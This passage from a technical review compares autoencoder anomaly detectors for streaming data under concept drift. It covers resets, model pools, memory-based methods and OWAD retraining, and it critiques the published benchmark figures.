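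The results depend heavily on the variational design. In a test without drift, an ordinary autoencoder (β = 0) had an AUC of 0.489, no better than guessing, while the AUC was 0.872 with β = 0.1 and 0.927 with β = 1. These figures come from the last 1,000 inputs of the stream, which would contain about ten anomalies in each run. The comparison probably understates what a well-designed plain autoencoder can do. On five of the ten streams, the narrowest hidden layer was wider than the input, and in one case it had eight units for an input of two numbers. A plain autoencoder of that shape has no bottleneck to stop it from copying anomalies, and the variational one is restrained only by its penalty.

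### Results on ten streams

Nine of the streams have drift at a known time. The tenth, Arrhythmia, consists of heartbeat recordings, and nobody knows whether or when it drifts. Anomalies make up 1% of the inputs in the nine and about 18% in Arrhythmia. Sea, Sine and Circle are artificial and have two features each, and Vib simulates vibrations. The others are altered versions of real data, including card payments from September 2013. The table gives the G-mean averaged over each whole stream, both before and after drift.

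| Stream | What happens to the normal data | Pretrained baseline | Updating only | Updating and resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | Crosses a line, later returns | 0.640 | 0.655 | 0.868 |
| Sine | Crosses a curve | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.791 |
| Circle | Moves from inside a circle to outside | 0.467 | 0.552 | 0.760 |
| Vib | Mean rises from 0 to 3 over 1,000 inputs | 0.884 | 0.910 | 0.945 |
| Fraud | All features shrink to a tenth, later return | 0.741 | 0.814 | 0.821 |
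| MNIST-01 | Images of the digit 0 shift by up to 10% | 0.640 | 0.719 | 0.744 |
| MNIST-multi | The same, with nine kinds of anomaly | 0.636 | 0.680 | 0.825 |
| MNIST-23 | The digit 2 replaces the digit 0 | 0.490 | 0.715 | 0.799 |
| Forest | Four types of tree cover instead of two | 0.308 | 0.677 | 0.817 |
| Arrhythmia | Unknown | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.845 |

Resetting beat updating alone on every stream, by between 0.001 (Arrhythmia) and 0.213 (Sea). Two of the three largest gains came from Sea and Circle, where the normal and anomalous regions swap places, as they do in Sine. After a swap, the old network reconstructs the new anomalies well and the new normal data badly, so most of what it learned makes detection worse. A swap is therefore the most favourable case for resetting. Kyoto network traffic came close to one in 2014 and 2015, but most drift is less extreme.

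At an anomaly rate of 1%, these three swaps change the distribution of inputs, although Li and colleagues describe them as changing only the boundary between normal and anomalous. Before a swap, 99% of the inputs lie on one side of the boundary, and afterwards 99% lie on the other. The test detects the swaps because the inputs have moved. If only their labels changed, no test on unlabelled data could detect it.

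The length of a stream also affects the comparison. The digit streams contain only 5,000 images, with the drift halfway, so each network in the updating-only system gets between two and five updates afterwards, and the first uses mostly data from before the drift. A longer stream would give the system more time to catch up. But stream length does not explain the whole gap, because updating alone still trailed by 0.140 on Forest, where 50,000 inputs follow the drift, enough for at least 16 updates of every network.

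Other methods won on four streams. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the area around a point is with the areas around its neighbours, reached 0.990 on Vib. An isolation forest narrowly won on MNIST-01 (0.747), ARCUS on Sea (0.880) and MemStream on Sine (0.808). ARCUS and MemStream are autoencoder methods that retain more of what they learned before a drift. By AUC, the full method came first on only four of the ten streams.

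Some of the published averages are inconsistent with each other. The average G-mean over time cannot exceed the square root of average recall times average specificity. On Forest, the full method's recall of 0.857 and specificity of 0.700 allow a G-mean of at most 0.775, but the published value is 0.817. Another detector, METER, has a G-mean of 0.580 on Sea, although its recall of 0.000 should put the G-mean near zero. AUC must also be at least recall times specificity, because every flagged anomaly scores higher than every unflagged normal input. The local outlier factor's G-mean of 0.990 on Vib therefore implies an AUC of at least about 0.98, but the published value is 0.525.

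Li and colleagues may have averaged the measures differently or chosen separate settings for each. Either way, differences of a few hundredths mean little. The advantage of resets on Sea and Circle is more credible because it is large in every measure. On Circle, for instance, AUC rises from 0.532 with updating alone to 0.788 with resets. The evidence on Forest is mixed because resets raise AUC from 0.509 to 0.756, but the recall and specificity figures imply a G-mean gain of only about 0.02.

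### What the baseline tests

Li and colleagues kept the baseline's weights fixed after pretraining and describe its threshold as adaptive, so it could have shown how well an unchanged model performs when only the threshold moves. On Forest, however, its specificity was 0.146, meaning it flagged 85% of normal inputs. At most half of any set of scores can lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a single network whose threshold followed recent scores could not have flagged that many over a long stream.

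The baseline may combine ten networks, as the full method does. Even then, ten networks that each flagged 15% of inputs independently would together flag about 80%, and networks trained on the same data tend to agree, which would lower that figure. The updating-only system, which certainly recomputed its thresholds, flagged 31% of normal inputs on the same stream. The baseline therefore behaves more like a frozen model with a frozen threshold, and its G-mean makes the case for updating look stronger than it is.

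AUC is a fairer guide than G-mean here because it does not depend on a threshold. On Forest, updating raised AUC only from 0.490 to 0.509 but more than doubled G-mean, so at least part of the G-mean gain must have come from better thresholds rather than better ranking. On Sine, updating raised AUC from 0.514 to 0.800, so the frozen model's ranking was out of date, and changing its threshold could not have fixed that.

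### What the alarms would look like

On MNIST-23, the full method had a recall of 0.962 and a specificity of 0.659. Among 1,000 images with ten anomalies, it would flag nine or ten anomalies and about 338 normal images, so fewer than 3% of the flagged images would be anomalies. If anomalies made up 0.1% of the stream and both rates stayed the same, only about 0.3% of the flagged images would be anomalies.

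The false alarm rate is high because a threshold of one standard deviation above the mean already flags a sizeable share of normal inputs, and any one of the ten networks can raise an alarm. Li and colleagues also tried requiring two or five networks to agree. Requiring two gave a similar G-mean and requiring five gave a lower one, and they kept the rule of one because it had the highest recall. That choice suits applications where missing an anomaly does serious harm and alarms are easy to check.

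On the Fraud stream, which method looks better depends on the measure. The full method caught 75.5% of the fraud and flagged 5.6% of legitimate payments, so if 1% of payments were fraudulent, about 12% of its alarms would be real. ARCUS caught 62.0% of the fraud but flagged only 0.2% of legitimate payments, so about 76% of its alarms would be real at the same fraud rate. ARCUS had a much lower G-mean, 0.619 against 0.821, but a bank with few investigators would probably prefer it.

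### The cost of a reset

Between an abrupt drift and the alarm, the old networks classify the new normal data as anomalous, and G-mean falls to zero. In the streams that Li and colleagues examined closely, performance returned to about its earlier level after two updates of the new networks. With training windows of 1,000 inputs or more, recovery probably takes at least 1,000 new inputs, which may be a few minutes of network traffic but about six weeks of data from an hourly sensor.

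The p-value threshold for triggering an alarm involves a similar trade-off. A stricter threshold delayed detection but gave better performance after the drift, probably because the buffer had longer to fill before the new networks trained on it.

The harmful reset described at the start of the report came from a version with a single drift detector, which raised one false alarm in each of two streams. Requiring all ten networks to agree prevented both. Li and colleagues report that this rule missed no real drift, though most of their drifts were abrupt and large. On MNIST-23, using ten networks instead of one increased the reset time from 1.1 to 8.5 seconds and raised G-mean from 0.701 to 0.799.

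Updating without resets also has a drawback, a tradeoff between adapting quickly and performing well later. Li and colleagues varied the training window of a single network from 100 to 2,000 inputs. The network with the smallest window adapted fastest after the drift but ended up worse, while the one with the largest window adapted slowly and ended up best. They mixed window lengths across the ten networks to get some of both.

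The amount of training per update matters too. *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection in Streaming Data with Incremental Learning* (Li, Malialis and Polycarpou, 2023) tested between one and 500 passes through the window at each update. One or ten passes worked best, because longer training made the network fit the latest inputs too closely.

### When updating beat resetting

The 2023 paper introduced strAEm++DD, the predecessor of VAE++ESDD. The method used one ordinary autoencoder, a training window of 1,000 inputs and the same Mann–Whitney test with a warning and an alarm. Its threshold was the 80th percentile of recent errors, so by design it flagged about a fifth of inputs. It stopped updating the autoencoder during a warning to avoid training it on data that might belong to the new distribution.

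Li and colleagues tested strAEm++DD on four streams and compared it with the same autoencoder without resets. Resetting did better on Sea, Circle and MNIST-23, where the normal data changed completely. On MNIST-01, where images of the same digit only shifted slightly, updating alone did better. The researchers explain that the old data were still useful there, and that the new network needed more time and examples to reach the same performance.

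In the 2026 results, resetting scored slightly higher than continuous updating on MNIST-01, at 0.744 against 0.719. The reason is unclear because the method had also changed by then, with ten networks instead of one, a variational design and a different threshold. The gap is also small enough that inconsistencies between the published tables could explain it. The earlier explanation is still plausible, and it gives a rough rule that resetting helps when the old data have become misleading, not just slightly out of date.

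### Runs of anomalies that look like drift

The calculation above implies that about 38 high scores in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. The test cannot distinguish drift from a fault that lasts for 38 inputs. Voting does not help, because all ten networks receive the same inputs. If the system treats a fault as drift, it also trains the new networks on a buffer full of faulty inputs.

When anomalies make up 1% of a stream and are spread through it, a window of 200 inputs contains only about two, so the problem rarely arises. *Unsupervised Incremental Learning with Dual Concept Drift Detection for Identifying Anomalous Sequences* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2024) tested a harder case by adding runs of 50 to 200 consecutive anomalies. The performance of strAEm++DD, here with a variational autoencoder, dropped sharply when these runs occurred.

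Their alternative, VAE4AS, sends only inputs that it has classified as normal to the drift test, which compares their codes with earlier ones. This keeps anomalies out of the test, but it can also keep out normal data that has drifted. After a second drift in one experiment, the model classified all the new normal data as anomalous, so none of it reached the test. The system never detected the drift, and G-mean fell to zero.

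Li and colleagues solved this by adding a second test that measures how far the 50 most recently flagged inputs lie from a stored sample of known anomalies. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the system treats the change as drift and trains a new model on the flagged inputs. With both tests, it detected both drifts. But the operator has to supply the known anomalies and choose the limit in advance. A new kind of fault could also lie far from the known anomalies, and the system would then learn it as normal. The experiments largely avoided this situation, because no run of anomalies followed a drift for up to 1,000 inputs.

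### What a test on the scores can detect

The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) covers the general idea behind these detectors, that a rise in an autoencoder's average error indicates drift. It concludes that such tests are not reliable for finding drift as such. Given enough data, a reliable detector would almost certainly give the right answer for any kind of drift. A test on a model's errors cannot do this, because some changes in the data leave the errors unchanged. In the two-sensor example, the drift of (3, 3) does not change the plain reconstruction errors at all, so the test would not react to it however long it ran.

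Whether that is a defect depends on what the operator wants. An operator monitoring a machine for changes needs to know about the drift of (3, 3). For this reason, *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024), on leaks in water networks, recommends testing the data directly. An operator who only wants a detector to keep working may not care, because the old autoencoder still reconstructs the new normal data.

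False positives are a bigger problem for resets than for continuous updating. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) proves that changes in a model's loss match changes in the best model only if the lowest achievable loss stays constant. For example, if the two sensors only become noisier, the mean error rises and the test would soon raise an alarm, but the diagonal is still the best one-number code. After a reset, a new network would have to learn the same line again from a few noisy examples, when raising the threshold would have been enough.

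A reset does help after a recalibration, because the new normal data lie along a different line. As shown earlier, the average score cannot distinguish a recalibration from extra noise, but the signed errors can, because only a recalibration gives them a constant offset. The Mann–Whitney test used by Li and colleagues detects falls as well as rises in the scores, so it could trigger a reset that discards a good network simply because the normal data had become easier to reconstruct.

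Frequent testing adds further false alarms. According to the survey, statistical tests become less reliable when applied repeatedly to overlapping windows. A stream of 100,000 inputs contains 500 non-overlapping windows of 200, and 500 independent tests at a p-value threshold of 0.001 would raise at least one false alarm in 39% of streams without drift. VAE++ESDD tests more often than this, after every input. The vote among its ten networks reduces false alarms, but by less than ten independent votes would, because the networks compare nearly the same data.

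### Does the alarm matter, or only the fresh start?

A rise in performance after a reset doesn't prove that the test found real drift. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that a model that often restarts on recent data may improve even without real drift, since neighbouring inputs in a stream tend to resemble each other. They cite earlier comparisons in which drift detectors that raised more alarms tended to perform better, up to a point.

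Their other objection concerns the windows. If the mean of the data climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over a window, the window's two halves have means of about 2.5 and 7.5, and neither describes the data at the start or the end. The comparison also depends on where the researcher divides the data, and only artificial streams have labels showing where a drift began. The buffer used for a reset may therefore contain data from halfway through a change. On Vib, where the drift takes 1,000 inputs, a reset after an early alarm would train the new networks on a state that is about to disappear.

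Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the argument with classifiers on 11 streams of real or partly real data. They compared classifiers that restarted after a detected drift, others that restarted at fixed intervals, and ordinary random forests, some of them retrained regularly. The ordinary methods often did better than the drift-aware ones, and the type of classifier often mattered more than whether it responded to drift. These results apply only partly to anomaly detection, because the classifiers received the correct label after every prediction. An autoencoder gets no such correction, so a bad update can go unnoticed for much longer.

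Li and colleagues did not include a version that resets its networks on a schedule, without testing for drift. Their results therefore show that resets helped after large drifts whose timing they had chosen, but not how much of the benefit came from the drift detector. Timing probably matters a great deal after an abrupt swap such as Circle, since a scheduled reset could come thousands of inputs too late, but it may matter little for the slower or smaller drifts.

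### A frozen copy beside an updated one

A reset discards the only record of what the operator originally accepted as normal. Komorniczak (2026) avoids this in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* by keeping two copies of one autoencoder. One copy trains further after every detected drift so that it can detect the next. The other flags inputs with reconstruction errors that were rare in the original data, and it stays frozen until someone confirms that a new kind of data is legitimate.

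The drift test differs from the Mann–Whitney procedure. The stream arrives in batches of 200 inputs, and the method stores 1,000 earlier errors as a reference. It draws 30 errors at random from the reference and 30 from the new batch, tests whether the new ones are higher on average, and repeats this 15 times. If at least five tests are significant, it declares drift, trains the first copy on the new batch and empties the reference. The method stores one number per reference input instead of the full input. Only higher errors count as drift, so data that are easier to reconstruct do not trigger an update.

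Komorniczak tested the method's drift detection against six other unsupervised detectors on 1,950 artificial streams with 50 features and sudden changes. The method ranked first, second and third on three measures of the timing and number of alarms, although its first place was a statistical tie. These streams included both drifts and new classes, and Komorniczak counted a new class as a drift, so a detector did not have to distinguish the two to be correct.

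The frozen copy detected new classes much better when they were more distinct. In streams with nine new classes, it recognised 95% of their inputs when the classes lay far apart and 41% when they lay close together, and it wrongly flagged 15% and 17% of known inputs, respectively. It had the best average rank for balanced accuracy (the mean of the success rates on new and known inputs), but this was again a statistical tie.

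The streams in this second experiment had new classes but no drift in the known classes, so the experiment did not test the main reason for keeping two copies. If the known classes had drifted, the frozen copy would probably have flagged their data as new, as a fixed autoencoder does.

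## Stream experiments: keeping the old model and adapting around it

Komorniczak's frozen copy records what the operator first accepted as normal. Old models are even more useful when old conditions return, as they do in a heating plant every winter or on a machine that alternates between two products. A system that resets after every change has to relearn each state when it returns. If recovery takes about 1,000 inputs, as estimated above, a machine that records one reading a minute and switches products daily would have a partly trained detector for about 17 of every 24 hours. Continuous updating has a similar problem, because the network gradually forgets the product that is not running.

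Training one network on both states avoids the relearning but doesn't account for context. A cutting force that is normal for steel may mean a jammed tool when the machine is cutting aluminium, but a network trained on both materials will reconstruct it well either way. The detector therefore has to keep what it learned earlier and determine, without labels, which part of it applies now.

### A pool of autoencoders

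ARCUS, which Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps several autoencoders and weights them by how well each fits the current data. (This is not the group that built the normalised autoencoder.) The stream arrives in batches of 512 inputs. For each model, ARCUS compares the average score on the current batch with the average on the batch that last updated the model, and computes a reliability

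r = exp(−b · ε² / (s_max − s_min)²),

where b is the batch size, ε is the difference between the two averages, and s_max and s_min are the highest and lowest scores in the two batches. If the average moves by 1% of the range of scores, r is 0.95. If it moves by 10%, r is 0.006, and the model has almost no influence. When winter returns, the winter model's average error goes back to its old level, so the model regains its weight on the first winter batch without any training.

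After scoring a batch, ARCUS combines the models' reliabilities into a pool reliability, 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, which is high if at least one model fits the batch. If the pool reliability is 0.95 or more, only the most reliable model trains on the batch. Otherwise ARCUS trains a new model on the batch and merges it, by averaging weights, with any existing model that produces similar codes.

This test is sensitive. If errors followed a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, a pool of one model would fail it in roughly 30% of batches even without drift. A false alarm does little harm, though, because the extra model should merge back into the old one. On three streams with known concepts, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained on the same concept mostly had code similarities above 0.8, the threshold for merging, while models trained on different concepts never exceeded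 0.02.

The ARCUS experiments used ten streams with 1% anomalies and three existing autoencoder methods inside the pool. In the four artificial streams, made from images of digits and clothing, each concept lasted between one and four batches and could return. Four others, called INSECTS, contain optical sensor readings of flying insects at changing temperatures, with one species of mosquito as the anomaly. Compared with the same three methods when each used a single model trained on every batch, the pool raised AUC by 10.7%, 6.3% and 9.7% on average. For instance, on digits with abrupt, recurring changes, it raised the AUC of RAPP, an autoencoder method that also compares hidden-layer activations, from 0.860 to 0.909.

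The choice of autoencoder often mattered more than the pool. On the INSECTS stream with abrupt drift, RSRAE, which adds a linear layer to the code, had an AUC of 0.797 with plain updating and 0.814 in the pool, while RAPP reached only 0.631 in the pool. Yoon and colleagues did not test a frozen model or one that resets because they considered both unworkable, so their results show an advantage only over continuous updating.

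### One autoencoder per state

STAD, which Li and Müller introduced in *State-Transition-Aware Anomaly Detection Under Concept Drifts* (2023), scores data with one autoencoder at a time. It stores an autoencoder for each state of the data, together with a histogram of that state's codes. It compares the latest 50 codes with up to 200 earlier ones, testing each number in the code separately, and declares drift only if every number has changed significantly. It then switches to a stored autoencoder whose histogram is close to the recent one, or trains a new autoencoder if there is no close match. The old autoencoder keeps scoring until the replacement is ready.

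Because the test uses codes instead of errors, it can detect drift along the learned subspace, such as the drift of (3, 3) in the two-sensor example, which leaves the errors unchanged. A weakness of the matching step is that the recent codes come from the current encoder, and nothing makes separately trained encoders give the same code number the same meaning. The result also depends on how close a match has to be. With a loose limit, STAD created only two states and switched between them, and with a very strict one it trained a new model after almost every drift. Li and Müller chose the limit by trial.

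Li and Müller tested STAD on artificial streams of sine and cosine waves whose patterns returned after each change. When the two waves swapped abruptly and often, STAD's AUC was 0.883, against 0.742 for LSTM-AD, which predicts the next reading. On server data that they joined so that one machine's data came back, STAD reached 0.755 and LSTM-AD 0.562, but HTM, another prediction method, reached 0.813. On forest cover data, LSTM-AD reached 0.977 and STAD 0.751. They did not compare STAD with a version that trains a new autoencoder after every drift, so the experiments cannot show how much reusing old models improved detection.

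### A memory of recent codes

*MemStream* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2021) stores examples instead of models. It trains a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild clean inputs from noisy ones, on a small normal sample, then uses only the encoder. A memory holds the codes of recent inputs, and a new input's score is the distance from its code to the nearest stored one. If the score is below a limit, the new code replaces the oldest.

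The size of the memory determines how long an old state counts as normal. If each of d features has a standard deviation of σ, inputs lie roughly σ√d from their mean. Once the mean has moved twice that distance, old and new data barely overlap, and the memory should no longer contain the old data. If the mean moves by α with each input, the memory should hold fewer than about 2σ√d/α codes. With ten features, σ = 1 and a drift of 0.01 per input, the limit is about 630 codes.

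Unlike drift, recurring conditions favor a longer memory. Bhatia and colleagues note that a memory longer than one full cycle prevents false alarms about periodic changes. For hourly readings with a yearly cycle, that means at least 8,760 codes, far more than the drift in the example allows. Such a long memory also hides anomalies that depend on the season, because a winter-like reading in July would closely match the winter codes.

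The best memory size varied widely in their tests. On KDD99, a 1999 collection of network connections, AUC was 0.980 with 256 codes and 0.811 with 1,024, while on a cleaned version of the same data it kept rising up to 16,384 codes. Updating the memory helped moderately. On KDD99, AUC was 0.938 with a fixed memory and 0.980 when new codes replaced the oldest. The encoder can also go out of date, and periodically fine-tuning it raised AUC substantially on a stream of more than a million records.

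MemStream's code is usually twice as long as the input, unlike the codes of most autoencoders used for detection. Bhatia and colleagues prove that an encoder that shortens its input can give an anomaly the same code as a normal input. In the two-sensor example, an encoder that keeps only the position along the diagonal gives fault A's reading, (2.3, 1.7), the same code as the normal reading (2, 2), so the distance between the codes is zero. Reconstruction error detects that fault easily but misses the point (100, 100), which the distance between codes would detect.

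### New weights for unfamiliar inputs

*METER* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) keeps one autoencoder trained on the first 20% of the stream and temporarily changes its weights when an input looks unfamiliar. A small classifier estimates the uncertainty about whether an input fits the patterns in the training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a limit, a hypernetwork (a network that outputs the weights of another network) uses the input to produce a weight adjustment for every layer. The adjusted autoencoder then reconstructs the input, and its ordinary reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

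An anomaly is also unfamiliar, so it can trigger the adjustment. The hypernetwork is trained only to lower reconstruction error, and nothing in that training stops the adjusted network from reconstructing an anomaly well. Ranking still improved on the four INSECTS streams, where average AUC was 0.604 for the fixed autoencoder alone, 0.696 with the hypernetwork added, and 0.779 for the full system. The full system does some retraining, because it fine-tunes itself when uncertainty builds up over a window of 64 inputs. Without that step, AUC was 0.741.

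Zhu and colleagues also split one INSECTS stream into five consecutive parts and trained METER on the first. Fine-tuning it on each later part gave an average AUC of 0.740, compared with 0.768 without fine-tuning. They conclude that the early data already contained most of the patterns that came later. *Catching Every Ripple* reports the same test on DyMETER, METER's 2026 successor, with 0.796 with fine-tuning and 0.795 without, so fine-tuning made almost no difference.

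DyMETER adds a moving threshold and changes the score to

s · exp(λ · U · (r − s)),

where s is the reconstruction error, U is the uncertainty, λ is 0.6, and r is a reference error that starts at the largest one in training. Uncertainty lowers the scores of inputs with errors above r, which may be new normal data, and raises the scores of those below it. With U = 0.5 and r = 1, an error of 2 becomes 1.48. An error of 6 becomes only 1.34, however, so a severe anomaly can score below a mild one. This reversal needs errors of at least 2.4, which are unlikely if the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

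The paper attributes a 7.1% gain in AUC to the component that changes both the score and the threshold. A threshold cannot affect AUC, so the gain probably comes from the new score.

### Subtracting the trend

Kim, Park and Choo (2024), in *When Model Meets New Normals*, adjust the input before the autoencoder processes it. For each sensor they keep a moving average,

new average = γ · old average + (1 − γ) · mean of the latest window,

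and subtract it from the readings. The autoencoder reconstructs what is left. Adding the average back afterwards does not change the error. The network also takes a small training step on the time points whose errors fall below its threshold.

Detrending can restore a lost ranking. In the two-sensor example, the technician's recalibration adds a constant offset of (0.3, −0.3) to the normal readings. Once the moving average has absorbed this offset, the mean error of normal readings returns to 0.005 and the error of fault B returns to 0.095. With γ = 0.9, half of the offset disappears in about seven windows. The moving average includes every reading, even flagged ones, so it also absorbs a permanent fault A.

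The table gives the AUC of a simple autoencoder with each part of the method.

| Data | No adaptation | Detrending only | Updates only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment plant (SWaT) | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.892 |
| Server (SMD 2-1) | 0.674 | 0.749 | 0.689 | 0.764 |
| Spacecraft (MSL P-15) | 0.645 | 0.799 | 0.640 | 0.801 |

Detrending produced most of the gain on the server and spacecraft data, and updating produced most of it on the water plant data. Kim and colleagues chose several of the datasets for their large shifts, so typical gains would be smaller. On card payments, where little had shifted, AUC stayed at 0.943.

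They also tested their method on the Kyoto traffic record, where it raised the autoencoder's AUC from 0.441 to 0.639 for 2011–2013 and from 0.208 to 0.424 for 2014–2015. An AUC of 0.424 is still worse than guessing, and 0.639 is well below the 0.868 that an autoencoder reached without any updates when it received durations and byte counts as plain numbers. Careful preparation of the inputs would therefore have helped more than adaptation.

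### What remains of the reconstruction error

| Method | What it keeps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARCUS | Several autoencoders | Each model's score, standardised within the batch and weighted by reliability |
| STAD | One autoencoder per state | Reconstruction error, which can be converted to a likelihood |
| MemStream | An encoder and recent codes | Distance to the nearest stored code |
| METER | One autoencoder with adjustable weights | Reconstruction error |
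| DyMETER | One autoencoder with adjustable weights | Reconstruction error rescaled by uncertainty |
| Detrending with updates | One autoencoder and a moving average | Reconstruction error |

METER and the detrending method keep reconstruction error as the score and change the network or the input. Their results therefore support using this score only when another part of the method tracks the drift.

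ARCUS standardises each model's scores by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. If drift doubles every error, the standardised scores stay the same, which corrects the calibration without changing the model. However, anomalies score lower when many arrive in the same batch. Suppose normal errors average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.32, and attacks have an error of 10. With five attacks in a batch of 512, each one scores about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. If half the batch is attacks, each one scores only 1.0.

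### Why the published comparisons disagree

Most of these papers report that their own method beat its rivals overall, so reruns by other groups are a useful check. Zhu and colleagues reran ARCUS and MemStream on the INSECTS streams, with about 16% fewer inputs than Yoon and colleagues had used. The table compares their AUC figures with those Yoon and colleagues had published.

| Type of drift | RSRAE, updating only | ARCUS with RAPP | ARCUS with RAPP, rerun | MemStream, rerun | METER | DyMETER |
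|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0.797 | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.753 | 0.816 | 0.832 |
| Incremental | 0.765 | 0.600 | 0.597 | 0.348 | 0.795 | 0.814 |
| Incremental and gradual | 0.827 | 0.641 | 0.576 | 0.728 | 0.712 | 0.756 |
| Incremental and recurrent | 0.786 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.361 | 0.794 | 0.842 |

The reruns mostly reproduced the original ARCUS figures, but only for RAPP, the weakest of its three autoencoders on three of these four streams. Zhu and colleagues describe ARCUS as far behind METER on the abrupt stream, yet ARCUS with RSRAE had scored 0.814 there, close to METER's 0.816. Even a single, continuously updated RSRAE model averaged 0.794 over the four streams, slightly above METER's 0.779 and below DyMETER's 0.811. Much of the apparent progress from 2022 to 2026 therefore comes from the choice of base autoencoder.

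ARCUS did well on streams with quickly recurring concepts, even when researchers with competing methods reran it. On the four artificial image streams, its AUC in these reruns was between 0.759 and 0.901, and it beat METER on three of them. MemStream was close to random guessing on all four, with AUCs between 0.472 and 0.523, although the same reruns closely matched its original results on KDD99. These results support pooling when old conditions return every few batches, but yearly seasons return after a much longer gap.

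Li and colleagues, whose method resets its networks after drift, compared all three methods by G-mean. ARCUS narrowly beat resetting on Sea (0.880 against 0.868), where the original normal data return after 5,000 inputs, and MemStream did the same on Sine. But ARCUS scored only 0.311 against 0.817 on Forest, and it was also well behind on Fraud, although the original data return there too. The METER results are harder to use because of the contradiction in its Sea figures noted earlier.

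Part of the gap comes from the metric, because G-mean requires a threshold and ARCUS only produces scores. Yoon and colleagues evaluated it only by AUC, which doesn't require one. On Fraud, ARCUS raised very few false alarms, so a lower threshold would probably have raised its G-mean.

Batch size may also matter. Li and colleagues' streams deliver one input at a time, and ARCUS cannot score a single input because a batch of one has a standard deviation of zero. At ARCUS's original batch size of 512, a stream of 5,000 digit images would fill fewer than ten batches, and the drift would occur during the fifth.

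Datasets with the same name can also pose different problems. In Li and Müller's version of the forest data, the rarest type of tree cover, cottonwood and willow, is the anomaly. In Li and colleagues' version, it becomes normal after the drift. A method can therefore do well on one version and badly on the other without the results contradicting each other.

Drift alone cannot explain ARCUS's G-mean of 0.311 on Forest. The change comes halfway through the stream, so G-mean averaged at most about 0.62 before it, even if it was zero afterwards. The frozen baseline scored 0.308, which suggests a poor threshold or poor settings for this dataset as much as a failure to adapt.

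The way settings were chosen is a general problem in these comparisons. For each dataset, Yoon and colleagues used the number of layers and the learning rate that gave the best result, and Bhatia and colleagues chose the memory size and update limit in the same way. Zhu and colleagues searched for METER's thresholds but ran most rival methods with recommended or default settings. Choosing settings by AUC requires labelled anomalies, so an operator without them will probably get results closer to the reruns than to the original papers.

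## Comparisons of retraining policies

An operator who keeps only one autoencoder has to decide when to retrain it, on which data, and from which starting weights. The stream experiments often changed several of these at once. For example, a reset replaces both the training data and the weights. A few studies vary the choices more independently, but only some of them use autoencoders.

### When, on what, and from which weights

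The operator can retrain on a schedule or when a test detects a shift. If an abrupt drift occurs at a random time, weekly retraining happens half a week later on average. A test may detect the drift sooner, but it can also miss it or raise a false alarm.

The training data can be the full history, a sliding window of recent data, or a selected sample. The full history always includes data from before a change, and a sliding window includes them until it has moved entirely past the change. Suppose the operator retrains every week on the latest four weeks, and normal data change abruptly in the middle of a week. New data make up an eighth of the window at the first retraining after the change, and they don't fill it until the fifth, four and a half weeks after the change.

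Retraining can start from the old weights or from new random ones. Starting from the old weights takes less computation and needs no stored data, but the network may lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network trained from random weights can learn old conditions only if the operator has kept data from them.

### OWAD step by step

Han and colleagues object to scheduled retraining in security because someone has to label the new data each time to keep attacks out of the training set. Their 2023 method, OWAD (open-world anomaly detection), updates a model only after a test finds a shift, and people label only part of the new data.

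For an autoencoder, OWAD first calibrates the model's output by replacing each reconstruction error with the share of old normal inputs that had a smaller error. An error larger than 80% of the old ones becomes 0.8, and an error above all of them becomes 1. This keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot change AUC, but it spreads the old normal scores evenly between 0 and 1.

The second step builds a five-bin histogram of the calibrated scores for the old data and another for the new data, then measures the difference between them. To test whether chance could explain the difference, OWAD pools the scores, randomly splits them into two groups 1,000 times, and computes the p-value, which is the share of splits that differ at least as much as the old and new data. If the p-value is below 0.05, OWAD declares a shift.

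The earlier example with 20 degrees of freedom shows why calibration matters here. If the variance of normal data doubles, about 90% of the new calibrated scores land in the top bin, which held 20% of the old ones. If the operator instead only rescales the raw errors to lie between 0 and 1, and one extreme error is 20 times the old mean, the lowest of five equal-width bins extends to four times the mean. That bin holds nearly all the old errors and 99.5% of the new ones, so the histograms look almost the same.

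The third step chooses what people should label. OWAD gives every old and new input a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights with three aims: to reproduce the histogram of the new scores, to include many old inputs and few new ones, and to bring each weight close to 0 or 1. In an illustration with five old and five new inputs, OWAD keeps three old and two new ones, so a person has to check two instead of five. It also adds every new input whose score lies outside the old range.

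The selection uses only the scores, so an old input can stand in for a new one that looks completely different if their errors are similar. New normal behaviour with ordinary errors may never be shown to a person or added to the training set.

In the last step, the network trains on the selected inputs that people have confirmed as normal, with a penalty for changing important weights:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ* − θᵢ)².

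Here θᵢ and θᵢ* are the values of a weight before and after the update. The importance Ωᵢ is large if small changes to the weight strongly affect the network's output on old inputs. Old inputs that no longer match the new data contribute little to Ωᵢ, so the network can forget them.

### What each step of OWAD contributed

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on three applications, two of which use reconstruction error. To detect network intrusions, they used KitNET on the Kyoto traffic. To detect suspicious logins on Los Alamos National Laboratory's network, they used GLGV, a system that turns login records into a graph, and replaced its final supervised classifier with an autoencoder. The third, detecting anomalies in supercomputer logs, relies on DeepLog, which does not use reconstruction error.

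In the intrusion test, KitNET was trained on 50,000 normal connections from 2007, updated once with data from 2011, and evaluated by AUC on separate data from 2011 and later years. Each method could use labels for up to 30% of the new data. The login data cover only 58 days, and the columns show the first and third of ten test periods.

| Update | Intrusion, 2011 | Intrusion, 2013 | Logins, period 1 | Logins, period 3 |
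|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on old and new data | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Retraining on OWAD's selection | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| UNLEARN | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
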